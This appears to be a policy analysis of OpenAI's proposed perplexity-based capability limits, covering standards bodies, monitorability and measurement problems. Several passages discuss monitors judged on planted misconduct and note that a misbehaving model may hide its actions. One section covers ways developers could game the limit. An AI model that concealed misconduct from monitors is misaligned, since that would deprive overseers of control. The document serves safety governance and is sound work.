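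The finance minister's problem is different, because proof that the system was safe would not help her understand the tax code. Some people would accept a tax code she can't understand in return for better taxes, and others would not. No laboratory test can settle how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and OpenAI says that society must decide.

Other critics doubt that anyone can show a model is safe. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They were responding to Amodei's proposals, but their argument applies equally to OpenAI's second principle. If they are right, an honest assessor would never let a developer pass the limit.

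Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that even in September he thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The need for defence is a weak objection to a limit that everyone keeps, because attackers would have to use limited models too. The objection is much stronger if some developers ignore the limit.

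### Relative to which people?

Models are already ahead of people in some fields and behind in others. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that they are becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities. If the limit forbids exceeding people in even one field, developers passed it long ago, since a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic. A limit that forbids only exceeding people in every field would permit a model that can break into any computer, as long as it didn't exceed them in some other field. A rule about "most" fields has the same counting problem as the Sanders–Casar bill.

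The standard would also have to specify which people models are compared with. A model may be better than a typical adult at finding software flaws, but worse than the best specialist or a team of specialists with AI tools. OpenAI would let limits rise as human capabilities grow. If tools count towards those capabilities, a developer could help raise its own limit by selling people better AI assistants.

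It may be more useful to compare the model with the people supervising it, and only in fields that affect their control over it, such as deception, computer security and AI research. The important question would then be whether they can follow what the model is doing, and monitorability would measure the gap. OpenAI doesn't define "relative to people" this way, but the definition would fit its choice of the first condition. The definition fits less well with OpenAI's proposed measure of capability, a model's error in predicting text or code, because that error would be the same whether the supervisors were experts or beginners.

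### Developers who do not sign

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay setting out OpenAI's proposal announces no agreement between companies and no rule in force. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would have to accept the same measurements and restrictions, and that a voluntary pact might fail without government enforcement.

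Altman has suggested building on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. He thinks discussing perplexity could further the Accord's aims, which include common standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Accord is not legally enforceable, so it could help developers agree on a limit but could not make them keep it.

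A voluntary limit can last only as long as the signatories' lead over other developers. Suppose the strongest developer outside the agreement is six months behind, and the signatories need ten months to build an adequate monitor. The outsider reaches the limit in month six and continues. By month ten it has spent four months beyond the limit without a monitor, and the signatories have probably been under pressure to abandon the agreement during those four months. If the monitor takes only four months, the signatories can finish it while they are still ahead, although their lead shrinks to two months. The size of their lead over the strongest outsider therefore matters more than the number of developers who sign.

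A law would bind every developer in the country, but not those abroad. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the United States to seek such agreements and to use export controls. He also pointed out that companies in other industries don't base their safety commitments on their own tolerance for risk.

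Even if every developer obeyed a capability limit, it would not settle who may use the models below it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, but they argue that the limit is not enough without rules on access. If Ostler published the weights of a model just below the limit, other people could train it further until it exceeded the limit. The standard would therefore have to cover what others could make from Ostler's model as well as the model itself.

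### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and not anyone's proposal. All of its figures are invented.

> An accredited laboratory shall measure each model's log-perplexity, in nats per token, on a secret test set shared by all signatories, and shall repeat the measurement after every tenth of the planned training. The limit is 1.10. If a reading falls below 1.13, the developer shall stop training the model, secure its weights and inform the other signatories within 24 hours. It shall not resume training, or use the model outside the laboratory's tests, until the laboratory finds that a monitor flags at least 95% of planted misconduct and no more than 1% of honest work.

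Log-perplexity is a model's average prediction error per token, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A lower value means better prediction, so the limit is a minimum. The clause requires training to stop at 1.13 nats because the measurement might be off by 0.01 and the model might improve by another 0.02 before the next test.

OpenAI has specified only some of these parts:

| Part | What OpenAI has said |
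|---|---|
| Quantity | Specified in part: perplexity, alongside other evaluations that it has not named |
| Unit | Specified in part: it reports log-perplexity, but there is no common scale across developers |
| Method | Open: it measures its own models on its own code and hopes developers can find ways to compare |
| Limit value | Open: Pachocki expects new capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not propose that range as the limit |
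| Decision rule | Open |
| Consequence | Specified in part: developers do not pass the limit until they meet the condition; nothing on what follows a breach |
| Condition for passage | Specified in part: a focus on monitorability, with no test or pass mark |

The last row needs its own decision rule. If the laboratory plants misconduct in 500 tasks, a strict rule would pass a monitor that catches 485 (97%) but fail one that catches 480 (96%). Planted misconduct may be easier to find than real misconduct, because a model that misbehaves without instruction may hide what it did.

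The pass mark would have to depend on how widely the developer uses the model. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day and misbehaves in one of every 10,000. A monitor that barely meets the clause would catch 95 of the 100 daily incidents but also raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so staff would review more than 100 alarms for every real incident they found.

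## The case that such standards are premature

OpenAI wants an industry standard soon, but its proposal leaves most of the details open, so some people think it is too early to write one. Others think a limit on capability is the wrong subject for a standards body, even if the science matures. Both groups can cite how standards bodies have coped with bias in language models, which researchers have studied for much longer.

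### Fifty interviews about fairness

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, June 2025) asks which aspects of advanced AI international standards should cover, when they should be written, and by whom. Ziosi also led the Oxford memo that compared safety frameworks with risk-management standards. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for competing bodies, or use standards in government and business. They relied on interviews because standards bodies publish little about who drafts a standard, and there is no public record of who adopts one. They included users because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them, and one interviewee said that some see standards as the answer to every problem.

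The interviews centred on standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models. With an older system that only sorts job applicants, an assessor can compare the shares of men and women it selects. A language model writes text, and other companies build it into products for many different purposes, so there is no single comparison to make. Most existing standards on bias were written for systems that sort.

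The interviewees generally thought that international standards could help, but said few companies had adopted the ones on AI, except for ISO/IEC 42001. Industry groups and government institutes were publishing similar guidance faster, and companies felt overwhelmed by the choice. Interviewees also said that some leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. That obstacle may be shrinking, since OpenAI itself asked for a standard in an essay seventeen months later, although writing an essay takes much less effort than attending committee meetings for years.

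Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should keep to well-established problems, which they call "trailing-edge", and leave "leading-edge" ones to others. A standard for a shipping container can give its dimensions and the load it must bear, and the manufacturer needs no other document. They think standards committees are too slow to write tests for the newest AI models in that much detail. Instead, ISO would write requirements for procedures and management, which certification bodies can audit, while government AI safety institutes and industry groups would write the detailed tests. ISO could then require Ostler to test its models and halt a run that exceeds the limit, but it would not choose the 200 tasks.

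They also considered replacing ISO altogether, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost out to those of a newer body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. They rejected the idea for AI. Two networks must follow the same protocol to exchange data, so companies had their own reason to agree on one. No company needs a bias standard to make its product work, so pressure to adopt one has to come from governments and customers, and ISO already has a reputation with both.

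The study does not discuss capability limits, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that fairness is typical. Fairness is probably easier to measure than capability, because researchers had worked on it for years before language models arrived. But countries disagree about what fairness is, while hardly anyone disputes that a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is harmful.

### Fixing the wrong requirements

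The policy writer Dean Ball thinks official standards for frontier models would probably make safety and security worse. He argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that nobody knows what the best safeguards are. He also expects advanced AI to change what standards can achieve and what people want from them.

This could happen with monitoring. Suppose a standard had required developers to check every final answer for signs of misconduct, and models then began to write out their reasoning. Developers could have kept their certificates by checking only the answers, even though reading the reasoning works better. A standard that required chain-of-thought monitors today might also become outdated, since Pachocki already wants a successor to them.

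This objection applies less to a capability limit than to a required safeguard. If models beyond X are dangerous because people can't supervise them, better training methods won't make them safer. The test goes out of date sooner than the limit itself, because its tasks leak into training data and developers build better tools. Still, the first limit could be set too low, which would hold back useful models, or too high, which would give false comfort.

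Ball would instead have private auditors check whether developers follow the safety plans they publish. He compares this to financial auditing, without which nobody could trust a company's reported income. The comparison partly weakens his case, because financial auditors check accounts against principles that all listed companies share. Ball himself describes these principles as standards, written by a private body under a federal regulator. An auditor who checks Ostler against its own plan has no shared standard to apply, so Ostler's managers can still raise X.

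### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Committees are supposed to settle disagreements on technical grounds, which works well for the thickness of a steel wall, but several people told Roberts and Ziosi that it works badly for fairness. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the United States, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. An employer that interviews 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women stays above the threshold, because the women's rate is 82% of the men's. But one interviewee said that a standard based on the rule would be illegal to use in Britain. In a technical report, ISO and IEC avoided the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without dealing directly with what is fair.

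A capability limit raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that delaying a model by a year would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but would also delay medical treatments that could save 10,000 lives. Experts in testing can help check the estimates, but they can't use that expertise to determine whether the delay is worth it. Pouget and Zuhdi found that the people drafting the European AI standards felt similarly about judging risks to fundamental rights.

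Unequal influence within the committees is another reason for doubt. Each of the 45 countries participating in ISO and IEC's committee on AI has one vote, but some companies influence more than one country's position by placing experts on several national committees, and delegates from poorer countries often abstain. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while people from civil society struggle to find five. Wider participation can also slow the work, because newcomers who attended irregularly reopened questions that the others had almost settled.

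People who make this objection want a legislature, or an agency that answers to one, to decide how much risk is acceptable. A committee could still write the test and leave the legislature or agency to set the limit. The objection is stronger against an industry agreement in which developers set the limit, especially as OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. Companies need nobody's permission to hold themselves back, as OpenAI could reply, but the public may take their limit as a sign that everything below it is safe.

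### How long a standard takes

The ISO/IEC committee rules (2026) set out seven stages for an international standard. ISO's *Stage codes* gives the length of the enquiry ballot.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee studies a subject that may not be mature enough for a standard | At most 24 months without a proposal |
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee's chair shortens it |
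| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Until they reach consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Varies; the committee can skip this stage |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on a fuller draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft | 8 weeks for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | Varies |

A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a large committee at least five of those in favour must also supply experts. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though they can allow one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a draft test does not count towards the limit, which would help a committee working on capability.

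Work on ISO/IEC 42001 began in August 2020, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, and work on the rules for auditors began in January 2023, according to its *ISO/IEC 42006*. The table compares them with EN 18286, the European quality-management standard, counting from the Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act.

| Standard | Start | Draft | Finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
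| ISO/IEC 42001 | 26 August 2020 | 9 November 2022 | 18 December 2023 | About 40 months |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 27 January 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 7 July 2025 | About 29 months |
| EN 18286 | May 2023 | October 2025 | 14 October 2026, when it gained legal force | About 41 months |

ISO/IEC 42006 came out four months after the due date of 28 February 2025 that ISO/IEC had set.

The European Commission wanted the AI Act's standards by 30 April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The delay led the EU to postpone the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. Without the postponement, providers of recruitment tools would have had to comply ten weeks before the first harmonised standard took effect.

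Part of the explanation is that harmonised standards go through an extra check. An annex matches their requirements to particular provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the match (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). AI is also difficult to standardise because standards usually record methods that already give consistent results, while an AI model can give different outputs for the same input.

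Even a finished international standard can take years to become a European standard. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, published the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026, more than two years after the original. The European version of ISO/IEC 42006 was open for comment until 10 October, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026).

### What developers released in the meantime

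OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after ISO/IEC 42001 reached the draft stage, and GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before the standard was published. While the committee was working on ISO/IEC 42006, developers introduced reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

Ball estimates that new models arrived every six to nine months before developers learned to train reasoning models, and every three to four months afterward. He thinks noticeably better models could arrive every one or two months if AI speeds up AI research. ISO/IEC 42006 took 29 months to develop, which is long enough for three to five new models at the first rate, seven to ten at the second, and about 15 to 29 at the third.

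Critics are therefore right that standards are slow to develop, but this matters more for some requirements than for others. ChatGPT did not make ISO/IEC 42001 obsolete, because none of the standard's clauses depends on what a model can do. This is good evidence for Roberts and Ziosi's view that standards bodies should concentrate on management.

A numerical limit would be much more vulnerable to delay. Suppose a committee starts work on a standard that limits models to solving 50% of some set of tasks. If the best model solves 10% at that point and models improve by two percentage points a month, they will reach the limit after 20 months. If the standard takes 29 months, developers will have been past the limit for nine months when the standard appears.

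### Faster kinds of document

ISO and IEC also publish Technical Specifications, for subjects on which experts do not yet agree enough for a full standard, and Publicly Available Specifications (PAS), which can meet an urgent market need. A committee may publish its final working draft as either. ISO's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)*, the form for starting a project, notes that a PAS needs no formal proposal ballot.

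Technical Specifications on AI have not always been quick to develop. ISO (2025) gives November 2025 as the publication date of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which covers testing of AI systems. The project seems to have started under another number, since the draft's scope in ISO/IEC (2025) matches word for word the scope in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831*, which dates from January 2022. If they are the same project, it took about 46 months, longer than ISO/IEC 42001 took.

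A PAS may be faster, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the rules in their favor. They also expect even the fast procedures to remain slower than industry groups and AI safety institutes. A provisional document partly addresses the worry about locking in the wrong requirements, because people expect to revise it, but it doesn't give the experts any more authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

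### A stable method with a separate table

A capability limit could keep its figures in a separate annex, as a threshold standard could. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division for AI in general, because the same error rate may be acceptable in one use and dangerous in another. A general standard would define the tests, and a separate profile for each sector would set the pass marks. A profile for hospital triage software, for example, could set the minimum share of serious cases the software must detect.

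A frontier model does not belong to a single sector, so its profiles would have to cover dangers such as cyberattacks instead of sectors. If a public agency kept the table of limits, that would solve the problem of slowness where only the figures need to change, and it would leave the judgement about risk to a public authority.

It would not help when the method itself has to change. Suppose the table sets a limit of 50%, and laboratories then adopt a better tool that raises an existing model's score from 44% to 58%. The agency has to decide whether the model was over the limit all along or whether to raise the limit to match the new tool. Testing older models with both tools would show how the scores compare, but the difference may vary between models.

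### Agreeing on the test first

A committee could also write only the test method for now. In April 2026 Singapore presented a proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to test generative AI by benchmarking (giving a system a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (trying to make it misbehave). IMDA and EnterpriseSG, two government agencies, say in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that they want results other people can reproduce and compare.

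Bisconti and Galisai explain that reproducibility, for a system whose outputs vary, could mean measuring the system under fixed conditions, then changing the conditions in a controlled way and reporting how far the results move. Suppose a model solves between 44% and 49% of tasks in five identical runs, but between 38% and 57% when the laboratory rewrites the prompts. The standard would have to specify which prompts to try and how much variation is acceptable. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report 38% and a critic 57% for the same model.

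A test method needs no pass mark, so the committee can let others decide how much risk is acceptable. Mistakes also do less damage, because a poor test doesn't stop anyone from training a model until a law or contract refers to that test. A test method would also begin to supply a quantity that different laboratories can measure in the same way, which Kuch and Kirmes found missing.

According to ISO/IEC, the vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, ten months before Singapore's announcement. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. If the specification takes as long as ISO/IEC 42006 did, it will be published in early 2028.

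The scope is also narrower than the announcement suggests. ISO lists the project as a Technical Specification for systems that take text and produce text. A model that runs programs and breaks into computers would probably fall outside it, although that is the kind of model people most want to limit.

Singapore is also asking ISO and IEC to do work that Roberts and Ziosi would leave to faster institutions. The two approaches could be compatible if the ISO/IEC document covered how to run and report a test, while AI safety institutes supplied the tasks and replaced any that leaked or became too easy.

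## Can perplexity serve as the unit?

Even a committee that wrote only a test method would have to decide what to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. Perplexity suits standards work in one respect, because the laboratory needs no tasks, prompts or tools and so can't make a model look weak by choosing them badly.

### How to calculate it

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a laboratory takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

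L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e^L. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, L, is 0.83, so the perplexity is about 2.3. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. More than two-thirds of the total loss came from the last token, which the model gave a probability of only 10%.

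The conversions here assume natural logarithms, as does Taylor and McCoy's definition in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. If OpenAI had used base 2, its figure of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 would mean a perplexity of 1.99 instead of 2.69.

### What OpenAI published

Pachocki's essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test data come from parts of OpenAI's internal codebase that the company kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Hindustan Times describes the test set as a fixed snapshot, so every model had to predict the same code.

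OpenAI links several levels to new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

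The differences look small. At a loss of 0.99 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is 37%, and at 0.70 it is 50%.

Progress has not been steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models, leaving out a newer internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and nearly three years at the earlier one.

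Progress was also uneven over the period the first line covers. GPT-4 scored 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5, and the line takes more than three and a half years to fall that far, so most of the improvement must have come at the start. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart the same way. He sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improvement from GPT-5.3 on and a very large drop by GPT-6.2.

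Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If that contribution grows, developers could reach a limit much sooner than the earlier trend suggests.

### Different tokenizers

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. L is an average per token, so it changes with the number of tokens even when the model predicts the text equally well.

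Suppose two models each have a total loss of 250 nats on the same 1,000-byte file. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200, their losses are 1.00 and 1.25 nats per token. A standard that prohibits losses below 1.10 would rule out the first model as too capable and allow the second, although they predict the file equally well.

Dividing the loss by the number of bytes solves this. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so both models have a total loss of about 361 bits, or 0.36 bits per byte. This figure also indicates how far the text can be compressed, since good predictions let a computer store text in less space. Using either model, a compression program could shrink the file to about 45 bytes, not counting the model itself.

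The problem is large enough to change rankings. Taylor and McCoy tested 18 models on WikiText-2, a public collection of text. The tokenizer for Mixtral models produced 13.8% more tokens than the one for Llama 3. Before correction, Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity of 4.10 and seemed better than Gemma 3 27B, at 4.74. After Taylor and McCoy adjusted both scores to Llama 3's token count, Mixtral scored 4.99 and Gemma 4.90.

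OpenAI's series may contain the same error. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on this code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so a later model that still scored 0.91 would have improved. Models could therefore have made some progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4.

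### Different test sets

Microsoft has shown that scores from two companies can be compared. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by Mowshowitz, gives a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (A base model has finished pretraining but not later training.) Microsoft tested its model on OpenAI's test set, with permission, and uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. Suleyman calls this access a special case and says that comparisons across labs may need bits per byte and other test sets.

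A model's score in bits per byte still depends on the text used to test it. A company's code has its own libraries, naming habits and style, and a model trained on similar code will predict it better. Suppose Ostler's model scores 0.36 bits per byte on Ostler's code and 0.42 on a competitor's, while the competitor's model scores 0.41 on Ostler's code and 0.37 on its own. Lower is better, so each company could truthfully say that its model is better on its own code. If the limit were a minimum of 0.40 on Ostler's code, only Ostler would have to stop.

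A shared test set would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from code that several unrelated companies wrote and never published. Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that outsiders can't compare, because the trend within one family of models is already informative. That trend can show whether a developer is speeding up, but a limit shared by several developers requires scores that can be compared between them.

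### Progress that perplexity misses

Pachocki admits that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A model might solve 20% of a set of problems when it answers immediately and 60% when it reasons in writing first. The base model, and therefore L, would be the same in both cases.

He describes later training as bringing out abilities that pretraining has already created. If so, a limit on the base model would eventually limit everything built on it, but that might take a long time. Mowshowitz concludes from the chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. He also points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's log-perplexity, they could have complied and still made most of that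 progress.

Anthropic answered OpenAI's proposal on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's pretraining loss curve. The curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does. Mowshowitz had thought that securities law might keep Anthropic from releasing such figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more doubtful about using it as the basis for a limit, and says a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for its drawbacks. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

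People at METR have been more positive. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, is unsure that it is exactly the right metric but prefers it to training compute alone.

OpenAI itself asks for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". A rule could stop a developer when either the base model's perplexity or the finished model's test score reached a limit. This would cover both kinds of progress, but the test score, unlike perplexity, would depend on the tasks, prompts and tools used.

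### The unknown floor

No model can reach an L of zero on real code, because some of it is unpredictable. If a file contains a random 16-character key, and each character is equally likely to be any of 16 symbols, even a perfect model's loss on that key would be 16 × ln 16, or about 44 nats. In a file of 1,000 tokens, this adds 0.044 to L, which is most of the difference between 0.76 and 0.70.

The lowest possible value is called the floor, and OpenAI does not know what it is for its test set. The importance of a given improvement depends on the floor, so the table shows how much of the avoidable loss (the part above the floor) a model removes at each step under two assumed floors.

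| Change in log-perplexity | If the floor is 0.60 | If the floor is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 48% | 25% |
| 0.76 to 0.70 | 38% | 13% |
| 0.70 to 0.64 | 60% | 15% |

The last two steps are the same size. They remove similar shares of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.30, but the second removes much more than the first if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects this pattern, with smaller gains in perplexity producing larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor.

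Developers could set a first limit without knowing the floor, by choosing a value slightly below what they have already reached and stopping there. Spacing later limits is harder. If developers set one every 0.06 and the floor turned out to be 0.60, the gap between two limits could contain a much larger jump in capability than they had planned for. They would need to make the steps smaller as they went down, and would have to guess by how much.

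A laboratory could reduce the lowest achievable perplexity by deleting keys, serial numbers and other random strings from the test set. Some uncertainty would remain, because a programmer may choose between two equally good variable names and no model can reliably predict which.

### A small and private test set

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the chart is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

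A difference in age between the code and the models could produce such an artifact. If the snapshot contains libraries written in 2025, a model from 2023 will predict them badly because it has never seen them. A newer model will do better even if it is no better at learning. Outsiders can't check for this without knowing the dates of the code and of each model's training data. OpenAI could help by publishing the same series for text of different ages.

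Random error is easier to estimate. A test set may contain millions of tokens, but tokens from the same file tend to be easy or hard together, so the error depends more on the number of files. Suppose the average loss varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the test set has 400 files. The standard error is 0.3 / √400, or 0.015, so the 95% margin is about 0.03, which is half the difference between 0.76 and 0.70.

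The margin is less of a problem when every model is tested on the same files. Files that are difficult for one model are usually difficult for all of them, so the choice of files affects the differences between models much less than it affects their scores. A standard could remove the sampling error by defining its limit as a score on a specific set of files.

But somebody would have to keep those files secret for years. If the laboratory used new files each time instead, the sampling error would return. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and Ostler's model scores 0.718 on 400 new files. It fails under a strict rule, which requires at least 0.73, the limit plus a 0.03 margin for sampling error. With 1,600 files, the margin would fall to 0.015 and the same score would pass.

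### Whether lower perplexity brings new abilities

OpenAI's case depends on a connection between L and what models can do. Over many years, models that predict better have generally been more useful. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation but questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics that OpenAI saw at 0.76, since everything about the models was improving at once.

Even a causal connection would not show which ability appears at which value. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says nobody predicted it. Wei describes an older form of the problem in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He and his colleagues found that loss improved among small models while their scores on certain tasks stayed close to chance, and he had seen no substantial evidence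 that a smooth measure like loss could predict those scores.

If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady improvement in each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability, and someone who saw only the early scores would have trouble choosing the right value for a limit.

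Another objection, a mathematical one, predates OpenAI's proposal. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, studies models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. It proves that if a common type of model can copy some infinitely long string with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity approaches zero.

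Suppose a model has learned to copy 1,000 zeros and gives each zero a probability of 99.9%. If it then has to copy 999 zeros followed by a one, its predictions barely change, so it gets the first 999 digits right and the last one wrong. The loss on the wrong digit is 6.9 nats, but the average over all 1,000 digits is only 0.008, so the score is almost perfect even though the copy is wrong. The same trend appeared in a small model trained for the study and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

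Their second result concerns confidence. In a simplified case, a model chooses between two answers, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always assigns probability *c* to its choice. Its log-perplexity is −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln (1 − *c*).

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 99% | 0.93 |
| The same model with its confidence corrected | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

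The overconfident model is more accurate than the cautious one but has worse perplexity, so a capability limit based on perplexity alone would treat it as the weaker model.

In its account of OpenAI's proposal, PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers make a similar point, that a low score does not prove accuracy. This is true, but OpenAI is not proposing to use perplexity to check individual answers. For a limit, it would be enough that models with lower scores are usually more capable across a large and varied test set. The copying example does little to weaken that claim, but the confidence example weakens it more because a developer can deliberately change a model's confidence.

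Better evidence about the connection may come soon. MAI-2 Base is apparently the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2, which was still in later training in October. Its base score is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the finished models have similar abilities, that would support OpenAI's view of perplexity. If one is far better at mathematics or hacking, the difference must come from something L does not measure.

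### Training around the limit

Research teams have tried for years to lower perplexity. A limit would give them a reason to keep the measured value high, and they could do so in several ways without making the model any less useful.

The simplest trick is to make the model overconfident for the test. In the table above, this moves the score from 0.50 to 0.93, and the developer can reverse the change afterwards. A laboratory can counter this by itself adjusting the model's confidence and recording the lowest loss it finds. It would still have to watch for subtler tricks, such as training the model to predict badly only on code that resembles the test. Brief extra training on similar code might expose this, since a model that already has the ability should recover it quickly.

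A developer could also do some of the training after the test. Suppose Ostler pretrains a model on books and web pages, has a laboratory test it on code, and then trains it on a trillion tokens of code in what it calls a later stage. The certificate would no longer describe the current model. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between phases of training. A standard could require a new test after any further training on large amounts of text, but testing the finished model would not fully solve the problem, because training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at predicting raw code.

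Under this kind of limit, training on leaked test files would make a model look more capable than it is, so an honest developer might have to stop unnecessarily. On an ordinary benchmark, the same leak benefits the developer by making its model look better. A dishonest developer could also blame a leak whenever it got a score it didn't like, and the laboratory would need a second secret test set to settle the argument.

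### What a laboratory would need

Perplexity has an advantage over task tests once everyone has agreed on the details of the measurement. Two laboratories that run the same weights on the same text in the same way should get almost the same number, whereas their task-test scores could differ because one gave the model ten attempts and the other gave it one. Perplexity is therefore close to the kind of precisely defined quantity that Kuch and Kirmes say AI certification lacks.

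The details would include the text, the unit (probably bits per byte), and how much preceding text the model may see. The amount of preceding text matters because code that uses a function defined 5,000 tokens earlier is much easier to predict if the model can still see the definition. The details would also need to include the precision of the model's stored numbers, although this may matter little. Taylor and McCoy measured Llama 4 Scout at two levels of precision and got perplexities of 8.85 and 8.84, a difference of about 0.001 in L.

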